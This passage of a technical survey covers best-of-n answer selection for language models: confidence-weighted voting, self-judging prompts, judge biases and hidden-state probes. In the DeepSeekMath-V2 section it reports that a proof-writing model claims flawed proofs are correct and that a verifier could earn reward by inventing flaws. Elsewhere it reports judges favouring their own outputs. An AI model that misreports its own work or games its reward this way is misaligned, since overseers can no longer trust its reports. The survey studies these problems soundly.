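|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 216 | 189 | 36 | 12 |

With p = 0, every candidate has one vote, which is plain majority voting. As p grows, the top-ranked candidate eventually outweighs all the others together, and the method selects by self-certainty alone. If 15 is correct, both extremes fail and a middle setting succeeds. If 18 is correct, the weighting does harm.

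The value of p needed to reach the second extreme depends on n. With 64 candidates, the top one outweighs the other 63 combined only when p reaches about 44. At p = 1.2, the top candidate has just over twice as many votes as one in the middle of the ranking, so the number of candidates that gave each answer still matters a great deal.

Using ranks avoids two problems with using the confidence scores directly. Summing the scores of the candidates that give each answer makes the result depend on the scores' scale. Averaging them removes the advantage of a frequent answer, so a rare answer can win because of one overconfident candidate.

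On MATH, the best value of the exponent p rose from 0.5 with eight candidates to 1.2 with 64. Kang and colleagues suggest 0.3 for up to 16 candidates and 1.2 for 32 or more, but they recommend tuning p on part of the task's own data. The best value usually stabilizes within a few hundred questions. Tuning requires labelled answers, but far fewer than training a reward model.

The gains over a plain vote are small. On MATH with 64 candidates, the best exponent raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.1%. Gwak and Ritter tested p = 0.5 on 300 competition and university-level maths questions with two small Qwen3 models, averaging the results for two, four and eight candidates. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 26.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 33.9% to 34.7% with the 4-billion-parameter model. Althoubi found no significant gain from weighting in any of 280 comparisons with plain voting,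 which is a reason not to expect much more.

### Does the score depend on the reasoning?

Kang and colleagues argue that averaging over the whole response catches mistakes because an early error lowers the model's confidence in every later step. In their quadratic equation example, a response with a mistake at the start had low self-certainty throughout, even on later steps that were correct. If this explanation is right, the score should be less useful when the later steps are scored without the earlier ones.

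Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this idea. They drew ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini, on two sets of maths problems, a set of science questions and two sets of logic questions. They then scored the responses by self-certainty, average log-probability and entropy, and disturbed the scoring in several ways:

- They masked the attention between steps, so that each step was scored from the question and its own text.
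- They masked the question as well.
- They shuffled the order of the steps.
- They had a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, compute the probabilities.

The disturbances affected only the scoring. The candidates and their final answers stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from choosing different candidates.

Kim and Kim report that masking the context hardly changed accuracy. Averaged over the three measures and five benchmarks, accuracy went from 48.7% to 49.4% for Qwen and from 29.1% to 28.7% for Llama when the earlier steps were masked. When the question was masked too, it was 48.3% and 27.4%. The scorer then has nothing to check a step against, so any remaining signal must come from the wording of the step itself. Kim and Kim conclude that the measures mostly capture fluency and familiar answer formats.

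The paper also reports that Phi loses 6.9 points under masking. This loss appears to come from a copying error, because four of the five starting figures in Phi's column are identical to Qwen's. In the paper's other tables, Phi starts at 31.9%, the same as its average with masking.

The appendix has results for shuffling and the small scorer on a different scale from the main tables. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K is about 96% in the appendix and 36% in the main tables. The appendix figures are more plausible, since Kang and colleagues measured 82% for a single answer from the Llama model that has 27% in the main tables. The appendix also shows larger losses than the prose for most comparisons. This table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

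| Model | Shuffled steps, prose | Shuffled steps, appendix | Small scorer, prose | Small scorer, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Llama | 0.0 | −2.1 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Phi | +1.1 | −1.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

Self-certainty by itself was more sensitive to the choice of scorer than these averages suggest. With Qwen's responses and the small scorer, its accuracy fell by 4.1 points on average, mostly because it fell from 85.7% to 75.2% on AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. A half-billion-parameter scorer can judge how natural a sentence is, but it cannot follow a chain of deductions as well as an 8-billion-parameter model. The drop suggests that the larger model's probabilities contain some information about the reasoning on such tasks.

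Even a loss of one or two points may be large relative to the gain from selection. If choosing by confidence is barely better than choosing at random, disturbing the score cannot lower accuracy much. On the science questions, a random pick from Phi's responses was right 23.9% of the time, and selection with the undisturbed score was right 24.9% of the time in the main tables. When the gain is this small, stable accuracy is only weak evidence about what the score measures.

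Two other tests are also inconclusive. Rewriting each step in different words changed accuracy on 500 MATH problems by at most 0.2 points, but the instructions were to preserve all mathematical meaning and logical relationships, so a good measure of reasoning should also be unaffected. Cutting off the end of the responses made little difference either, especially for self-certainty. But the responses averaged 22,000 characters, not tokens, so a limit of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens would leave most of them nearly whole.

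Kim and Kim proposed a fix that subtracts half of the masked score from the ordinary score to isolate the contribution of the links between steps. In the text, they report a gain over self-certainty, from 38.7% to 39.1%, but in their table plain self-certainty is ahead on all five benchmarks, by up to 1.3 points, when nothing is disturbed. Accuracy for two of the three models was also highest, or within a tenth of a point of the highest, when nothing was subtracted.

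The experiments make it unlikely that the signal comes mainly from lower confidence carried over from an early error. They do not show that the signal is only fluency, and the size of the effect remains uncertain because the figures are inconsistent.

### Choosing among correct solutions

Several candidates can reach the same correct answer with reasoning of different quality, and voting cannot distinguish between them. Gwak and Ritter tested whether self-certainty can. When used to select answers, self-certainty did no better than voting. With the smaller Qwen model, it was right 25.4% of the time, against 25.9% for voting. With the larger one, it was right 33.8% of the time, against 33.9%.

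They then kept only complete responses with a correct answer. For each question, they compared the response with the highest self-certainty to a random one from the same group. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, graded each response separately and was not shown how it had been chosen or what the reference answer was. It gave one to five points each for whether the argument was sound, whether it justified its conclusion, whether it was free of contradictions, and whether it avoided needless repetition.

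The responses chosen by self-certainty won more often than they lost, by 13.2 percentage points with the smaller model and 11.7 with the larger. More than half of the comparisons were ties, some because the two methods picked the same response.

Gwak and Ritter ran the same test on a score based on how entropy changes over the response. They split each response into 32 equal segments and average the entropy in each. The score is high when entropy varies a lot over the whole response but changes little from one segment to the next. It did worse than the random pick by 7.7 points with the smaller model and by 0.5 with the larger. Self-certainty did better on soundness and consistency, while the entropy score did better at avoiding repetition.

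A preference for fluent text could also explain this result. The judge was instructed not to infer correctness from a confident style, but a language model may still give higher marks to reasoning that other language models can easily predict. No people checked the ratings. A modest practical use, which takes little extra computation, is to choose the answer by vote and then use self-certainty to choose which of the solutions with that answer to return.

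### Agent tasks

Oh and colleagues tested two small language models, Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, as agents, meaning that the models worked through each task in many steps, calling software tools and reading their results. The models made eight attempts at each task in four benchmarks, which covered chains of tool calls, a simulated online shop, office and banking software, and customer service for an airline. The table shows the average success rate of the selected attempts, in percent.

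| Selector | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight attempts | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Self-certainty (top 20 tokens) | 29.0 | 51.5 |
| DeepConf, last step | 31.4 | 53.2 |
| DeepConf, least confident tenth | 27.4 | 55.8 |
| Oracle selection | 45.4 | 67.5 |

A random pick would score the average of the eight attempts. Self-certainty did worse than that in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. The three trained reward models in the same test did little better, with averages ranging from 2.5 points below the random pick to half a point above it.

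Oh and colleagues attribute the result to the kind of text agents write. Self-certainty is high for fluent text, whether or not the text advances the task. A correct tool call is often an unusual string of names and codes, so it scores lower than polite conversation. An agent that chats fluently but never looks up the booking can therefore score higher than one that does the task.

The score also did not reliably identify failed attempts. Oh and colleagues measured how often a successful attempt had a higher score than a failed one, where 50% is chance. For four models on the airline tasks, the figure ranged from 49% to 84%. On similar customer service tasks for a shop, it ranged from 37% to 61% and was below chance for three of the four models.

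They propose a different score, which compares the model with an earlier version of itself:

log p_final(y_t) − log p_reference(y_t)

The reference is the model before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful responses. A rare token has a low probability under both versions, so taking the difference between their log-probabilities largely cancels out its rarity and leaves the change that training made. In one airline example, the agent correctly refused to cancel a booking. The ordinary log-probability was low for the tool calls and for "business class", a detail that decided the case, but the difference between the two models was positive for most of these tokens.

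Selecting by this difference succeeded 38.8% of the time with Gemma and 62.1% with Qwen, well above random selection. Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining the token scores for each task, which inflates these figures, although they report that a single fixed combination still beat the other methods. They also prove that, for an ideally trained model, the difference is proportional to how much better a token is than the model's average choice, as measured by the reward used in training. Any faults in that reward therefore carry over to the score.

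The method depends on having the right reference model. Oh and colleagues trained a model on a puzzle game and used its exact starting version as the reference. This let them pick a successful attempt out of 128 for each of 64 starting positions. With a related base model as the reference, the method beat a random pick by only 4.1 points. Most developers do not publish the intermediate versions of their models, so users often have only an approximate reference.

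## Asking the model to judge its own responses

Instead of token probabilities, self-evaluation uses the model's replies when a second prompt asks it to judge its own responses.

### Turning a reply into a choice

A model can judge a response in a single word. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled an answer from a model, placed it under the original question in a new prompt, and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False. They recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)" and called it P(True). A selector can compute P(True) for every candidate and return the one that scores highest. Each judgement usually takes much less computation than writing the candidate did, because the model only reads the question and candidate and produces one token.

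"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tested showing the model five of its own samples before asking whether one of them was right. For the question of who was the third president of the United States, the prompt listed James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, then asked whether James Monroe was right. The judgements improved significantly on short answers and less on maths and code. Some of the gain may come from counting, since Jefferson appears twice in the list.

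In a longer reply, the model writes a critique that ends in a verdict or a score. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that tells the model to check each calculation, look for gaps in the logic and finish with yes or no. Many candidates will get the same verdict, so a selector needs several critiques of each candidate and can rank the candidates by the share of their critiques that end in yes.

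The model can also compare candidates directly. In a pairwise comparison it picks the better of two, and the winners are compared in further rounds until one is left. A listwise comparison has the same format as universal self-consistency but asks for the best response instead of the most consistent one. In GenSelect, a listwise method, Toshniwal and colleagues prompt the model to group solutions by final answer, eliminate those with clear errors and compare the rest. More than 16 solutions strained the context window, so they ran a tournament for larger sets.

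| Method, with 64 candidates | Judging calls | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 64, one token each | 1 |
| Eight critiques per candidate | 512 | 1 |
| Every pair once | 2,016 | 1 |
| Pairwise knockout | 63 | 6 |
| 16-way tournament | 5 | 2 |

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in each critique or comparison, so counting calls can underestimate the compute used. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compares majority voting with a fine-tuned verifier that wrote 32 critiques of each solution, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH. The verifier needed eight times as much compute to match voting. It beat the best voting result by 3.8%, using 128 times the compute.

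### Is checking easier than solving?

The argument for self-evaluation is based on the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding it. A finished Sudoku grid is easy to check, but filling it in may take an hour. If the same is true for language models, a model could identify good responses that it generates only occasionally.

Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence that a model can judge its own answers. With their largest model, at 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general, where P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct. The difference grew with model size. But this comparison mixes answers to different questions. If a model gave every answer to an easy question a P(True) of 80% and every answer to a hard one 30%, the high-scoring answers would be right more often, but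 the score would not help choose between two answers to the same question.

The intuition also assumes that a model can check an answer without solving the problem again. It can check a Sudoku grid against the rules, or substitute a solution back into an equation. It may have no such test for a question of fact, since a model that misremembers a date has only the same memory to check it against. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks and found that judging helped most in maths and logic.

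They measured the benefit of a judge by supposing that a model samples answers until the judge accepts one. If the solver is right with probability p, and the judge accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the accepted answers are right with probability

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose the solver is right half the time and the judge accepts 90% of right answers. If the judge also accepts 60% of wrong answers, 60% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers, 82% are right. A judge's own accuracy can be a misleading measure of its usefulness. If the solver is right 80% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is also right 80% of the time, but it doesn't help choose among them.

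The main weakness of having a model judge itself is that it accepts its own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues found that models that solved problems more accurately did this more often. Gains were smallest when a model verified its own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family. In a related earlier finding, Kadavath and colleagues showed that models of every size could more easily classify smaller models' samples as right or wrong. They suggested that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers.

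Asking a model to judge its own answers may also add little if it already checks its work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that this is why the stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. This remains a hypothesis, because such phrases don't prove that the model actually checked its work.

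### The comparison with a random pick

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can pick the best of its own answers to a question. They sampled several answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, then showed them to the same model and asked for the best one. They compared the chosen answer's score with that of a random answer from the same set, so any difference came from the choice alone. They tested 14 models on GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores responses to a set of instructions.

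In 54 of the 56 comparisons they count, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random pick. The table shows some of the results, giving the percentage correct first for a random pick and then for the model's choice. On TruthfulQA, answers had to be both true and informative to count as correct.

| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 / 8.6 | 37.1 / 20.2 | 30.5 / 25.8 |
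| Llama 2 70B Chat | 42.5 / 36.6 | 47.8 / 46.2 | 48.6 / 49.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.6 / 60.9 | 58.8 / 55.4 | 61.1 / 60.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3 / 76.4 | 67.1 / 69.2 | 65.7 / 66.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 / 94.3 | 79.9 / 80.1 | 77.4 / 79.1 |

Both significant gains were on TriviaQA, one by GPT-3.5-turbo and the other by the base version of Llama 2 70B. Stronger models tended to do better, though their gains were still small. A small gain could mean that the model judged poorly or that the candidates were nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and comparing the model's choice with a random pick cannot show which.

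Jiang and colleagues tested whether the models could follow the instructions at all by making the wrong candidates easier to spot. They replaced them with correct answers to other questions in TriviaQA, and multiplied or divided them by 100 in GSM8K. The models then chose much better on TriviaQA and somewhat better on GSM8K. Adding more worked examples to the prompt, or examples with reasoning, hardly changed the original result. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the wrong answers themselves, which are plausible to a model because it generated them.

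### A True-probability below chance

P(True) did worse than chance with a much smaller recent model, Qwen3-1.7B. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 responses from the model to each of 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, at a high temperature of 1.5. They split the responses to each question into 16 groups of eight, took each group's most common answer, and tested whether P(True) predicted which of these answers were right.

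They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.47 over 192,512 groups, where chance is 0.5. The quarter of groups with the highest P(True) were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all groups.

Sakai and colleagues think the result is specific to this model and setup. They suggest that a small model sampled at a high temperature writes wrong answers that sound confident, then favors those answers when it acts as judge. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning, which was used to train Qwen3, makes a model's probabilities less reliable. They did not test either explanation by changing the temperature or the model.

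Their other figures make the reversal look less certain. Averaging P(True) over the eight responses in a group raised the AUROC to 0.61. If P(True) tended to be lower for correct responses, averaging should have made that clearer. Averaged or not, P(True) predicted correctness less well than agreement within the group, which reached an AUROC of about 0.70 without any judging calls.

### Reasoning models as their own judges

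Single verdicts from a stronger model also add little, but comparisons add more. Toshniwal and colleagues had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, write 64 solutions to each of 256 competition maths problems and then judge them.

| Selector | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward model (72 billion parameters) | 66.8 |
| Majority voting | 68.4 |
| QwQ, critiques of single solutions | 69.1 |
| QwQ, one listwise tournament | 72.1 |
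| QwQ, eight listwise tournaments and a vote | 73.4 |
| Oracle selection | 85.2 |

The critiques beat voting by about two problems, and the repeated tournaments beat it by about 13. A judge that sees two conflicting solutions can look for an error where they differ, which it can't do with a single solution. A listwise judge can also see how many solutions share each answer, so it has the information that voting uses. With DeepSeek-R1-0528, a stronger model, voting over 64 solutions reached 84.0%, and GenSelect repeated 32 times reached 87.1%.

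They also tested whether using the extra calls to generate more solutions would work better. With DeepSeek's model, 16 solutions and 16 GenSelect runs scored 87.1%, against 84.4% for a vote over 32 solutions. With four solutions and four GenSelect runs, the score was 82.4%, slightly below the 82.8% for a vote over eight solutions. However, another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the solution summaries that the QwQ judge read. That model did not rate any solutions, but its summaries determined what the judge saw.

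QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 received no training for this test in choosing between solutions. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) reports only modest gains from prompting in an earlier version of the method. The developers then collected a million choices made by reasoning models and kept as training data the 565,000 in which the model had picked a correct solution. This filtering used correctness labels but no reward model.

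In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B on the same task. They gave the model sets of 2 to 16 of its own solutions, of which at least one and at most half were correct, and rewarded it for picking a correct one. A program that compares mathematical expressions labelled each solution as correct or incorrect. The table gives each model's average accuracy over three maths competitions when choosing among eight of its own solutions.

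| Model | One sample | Voting | Choice by prompting alone | Choice after training | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1 | 47.0 | 37.9 | 51.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.5 | 67.5 | 67.1 | – | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9 | 70.2 | 73.5 | – | 77.8 |

Without training, the smallest model was hardly better than a random pick, as in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. The 4-billion-parameter model matched voting, and the largest beat voting by three points. Training lifted the smallest model from nine points below voting to five above. Most of that lead came from one competition, HMMT 2025, where the model scored 36.3% and voting scored 25.0%. On the other two competitions, it led by less than two points, or about half a problem out of 30.

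Training helped less with code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it raised the same small model's score from 34.7% with prompting alone to 36.8%, while oracle selection would have scored 45.6%. Toshniwal and colleagues give two reasons. A program with a bug can pass a limited set of tests, which makes the training signal noisy, and comparing programs requires considering edge cases and running time as well as the main idea.

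### Models that check their own proofs

Proofs have no final answer to vote on, so a selector has to judge the argument itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to write proofs was a poor judge of them. When asked for a proof and an assessment of it together, the model tended to claim the proof was correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

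The verifier was trained first, on sample proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and theirs. The verifier could still earn a high reward by correctly predicting a low score but inventing the flaws that justified it. To prevent this, a third model, trained on expert ratings of the verifier's reports, checked whether the flaws were real.

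The verifier then served as the reward model for the proof writer, which had to produce a proof and assess it. The reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the accuracy of the self-assessment at 0.24, so the proof writer received a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding it. Later rounds of training merged the two skills into one model.

The model attempted each of 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist 32 times and picked the attempt it had scored highest. These picks were significantly better than the average attempt. However, the grader was the verifier whose scores the model had learned to predict, so part of the improvement may reflect agreement with that verifier rather than better answers.

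Human experts graded a separate test, in which the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The search began with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, or 4,096 assessments before the first revision. Because the model also revised its proofs in response to the assessments, the scores don't show how much selection alone contributed. At run time, one model wrote and judged all the proofs, but it had learned to judge them through training that used expert labels and a reward model.

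Repeated checks help with proofs because one reading can miss a subtle flaw. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a dedicated verifier, also trained with a reward tied to expert judgements, reads each proof eight times, and the proof passes only if all eight readings accept it. If each reading independently has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of the eight will find it 94% of the time. The rule also rejects more valid proofs than a single reading would. If each reading independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, the proof fails 34% of the time.

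### Position and length

Position bias affects both these comparisons and universal self-consistency. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models choose between pairs of news summaries and showed each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the choice in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2.

Żatuchin (2026) found a similar problem in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, using data from 2025 in which models chose between two descriptions of the same product, paper or film. Across 27 runs, the order of the descriptions determined a median of 40% of the choices. Some models favoured the first description and others the second.

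If the order is random, position bias makes part of the selection random too. When position decides 40% of the choices, those choices are no better than random picks, and only the other 60% can benefit from the model's judgement. Shuffling the candidates, repeating the comparison and taking a vote takes more calls but recovers some of the loss, which is why each of the 32 GenSelect runs used a new order.

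Length can also distort scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges on a health benchmark and a coding benchmark favoured their own outputs more strongly as the outputs grew longer, which is consistent with long texts being harder to evaluate. Jiang and colleagues describe models repeatedly revising sentences that had to contain certain keywords. The score kept rising even when the revisions only made the sentences longer.

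### Self-preference with a single author

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above text by others that people consider equally good. Panickssery and colleagues measured it by pairing each model's summaries with summaries by other models and people. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' self-preference grew in proportion to how well they recognised them.

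Later studies disagree about how common self-preference is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Of the 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three were close to neutral. Żatuchin found no detectable preference for a model's own text over other models' text (an estimate of 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6).

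These studies all compare responses from different authors, but in best-of-n one model writes every candidate. A fixed bonus for the judge's own responses would therefore leave the ranking unchanged, like the constant in Wahi's example. The bonus still matters when a method relies on an absolute verdict, for example by sampling until the judge accepts an answer.

A preference for familiar wording can still affect the ranking. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) presents evidence that most judges favour text with low perplexity whether or not they wrote it, and that their own text tends to have low perplexity. Candidates from one model differ in perplexity, so such a judge would lean towards the most predictable one, much like a selector based on average log-probability. Perplexity doesn't fully explain self-preference. In the rubric study, judges still favoured their own outputs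 among texts of similarly low perplexity, clearly on code but only slightly on health questions.

The judge may also favour a candidate because it matches the answer the model would have given. Żatuchin raises this point about an earlier experiment in which models chose between a retrieved passage and one that a model had written. The preference for a model's own passages was much larger there, at 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes restates its own belief, so the experiment cannot show whether authorship or agreement caused the preference. Agreement can still bias the choice when one model writes all the candidates. If the model's most common answer is wrong, a judge with the same belief will tend to prefer the candidates that repeat it.

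## Probes that read correctness from hidden states

A probe uses the numbers a model computes internally while reading or writing an answer to predict whether the answer is correct. Prompting the model to judge its answer, by contrast, uses only its written reply.

A language model processes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for the token, updates it using information from earlier tokens, and passes it to the next layer. This updated list is the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, but any of the hidden states may contain information that is not apparent from those probabilities.

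### How a linear probe works

Let h(q, a) be the hidden state at a chosen layer after the model has processed question q and answer a. A linear probe turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

s(q, a) = σ(w · h(q, a) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. To find w and the constant b, developers collect answers with labels of right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0) and minimise the average of

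−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

This quantity is large when a wrong answer scores high or a right answer scores low. The language model doesn't change, and the probe for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,097 parameters.

A long response has a hidden state for every token, but a selector needs one score for the whole response. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, averages the states over the tokens before applying the probe. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, let the probe learn which tokens matter. From the hidden states of each token t, two linear formulas compute a score r_t and a weight g_t, which σ keeps between 0 and 1. The score of the response is the weighted average

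R = Σ g_t · r_t / Σ g_t

The probe in *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) is a small nonlinear network with about 2 million parameters that takes only the hidden states at the ends of reasoning steps as input.

The usual way to choose a layer is to train a probe on each one and keep the layer whose probe does best on validation questions. Often many layers work. Guo and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate right from wrong solutions to MATH problems with about 80% accuracy at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Li and Zhu got their best results from the upper layers of Qwen3 models, though not always from the last. In models that process both images and text, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear probe on an earlier layer beat one on the last layer at every model size.

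The selector returns the candidate with the highest score. Applying σ preserves the order, and b is the same for every candidate, so the choice between candidates A and B depends only on w · (h(q, A) − h(q, B)). Any part of the hidden state that depends only on the question cancels out.

### Detecting hard questions and ranking candidates

Like P(True), a probe can predict correctness well across questions and still be useless for selection. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. A probe that has learned only to recognise difficulty gives every answer to the easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. Over all 20 answers, its AUROC is 0.90, counting ties as half. But the ten answers to each question have identical scores, so the probe cannot separate the right ones from the wrong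 ones, as selection requires.

The 80% accuracy that Guo and colleagues measured comes from solutions to many different problems, so difficulty may account for part of it.

Kirin measured both abilities in Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Each question gives a few facts and rules of logic and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of each response and covered only responses that had not stated an answer by then. Across questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 questions with longer proofs, the probe reached 0.683, about the same as the 0.681 from combining token probabilities with simple features of each question, such as the number of rules.

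Kirin compared pairs of responses to the same question, one right and one wrong. The probe gave the right response the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question facts. A selector could use that signal, but a simple classifier based on the words and characters in the same 48 tokens did as well, at 75%. The probe also did little better than chance unless the wrong response reached its answer sooner than the right one. On GSM8K, it ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, which could be chance.

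Developers can train a probe specifically for ranking. Li and Zhu's training objective is the average of

log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

over every pair of a right candidate i and a wrong candidate j for the same problem. It leaves out problems on which all the candidates are right or all are wrong. Recognising a hard problem earns nothing under this objective, because both candidates in a pair share the problem.

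A probe that predicts correctness reasonably well can still give high scores to wrong solutions. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3 models restart from many points in their own wrong solutions to find where success became unlikely. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on final-answer correctness gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong solutions in which a single step had made success unlikely, and to 47% of those the model could still have corrected from every point tested. These figures do not measure selection directly, because a wrong candidate with a high score can still rank below a right one.

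Detecting likely failures also lets a system decline to answer. When Kirin accepted only the 70% of logic answers with the highest probe scores, 92.6% of them were right, compared with 88.4% when answers were ranked by surface features such as length. Fixing the failures is harder. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) used a probe to decide when a model should stop and ask a question about its unfinished solution. In most tests, a copy of the same model answered the question. The probe's predictions were reasonably accurate, but the interruptions were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to correct a wrong one.

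### Ranking answers that the model rarely gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models contain more factual knowledge than their outputs reveal. They define knowledge as the ability to rank answers to a question:

K = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher score) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

K depends on the scoring method. Three of their scores use the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model judges the answer correct when asked. The fourth is a linear probe on hidden states. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the probe's average K is significantly higher than that of every score based on output probabilities.

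They used about 1,700 questions about who someone's spouse is, which company made a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. These facts are hard to guess, and each question has a single answer. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a larger language model compared each answer with the reference. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it.

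The probe learned from 2,000 other questions of the same four types. Gekhman and colleagues expected that if they trained it on whatever the models generated, most right answers would come from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe could then succeed by recognising the question instead of judging the answer. They therefore kept only training questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a temperature of 2. They did not test whether this precaution made a difference.

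The probe gave a higher K than the other three scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type. P(True) was second highest in every combination, and the probe's advantage over it averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's answers and the reference answer made six distinct answers, two right and four wrong. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs.

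| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

K is 3/8 for the probability of writing the answer, 5/8 for P(True) and 8/8 for the probe. The probe ranks the answers perfectly but scores them all below 0.5, so a rule that accepts only answers above 0.5 would reject every one. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. In 9% of the study's questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it.

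The gain in accuracy from choosing among the 1,000 samples was much smaller than the gain in K. The table averages the three models.

| Selector | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
| Majority voting | 22.0 |
| Most probable answer | 22.3 |
| Probe | 23.7 |
| Probe, with the reference answer added if missing | 32.0 |
| Oracle selection | 44.3 |

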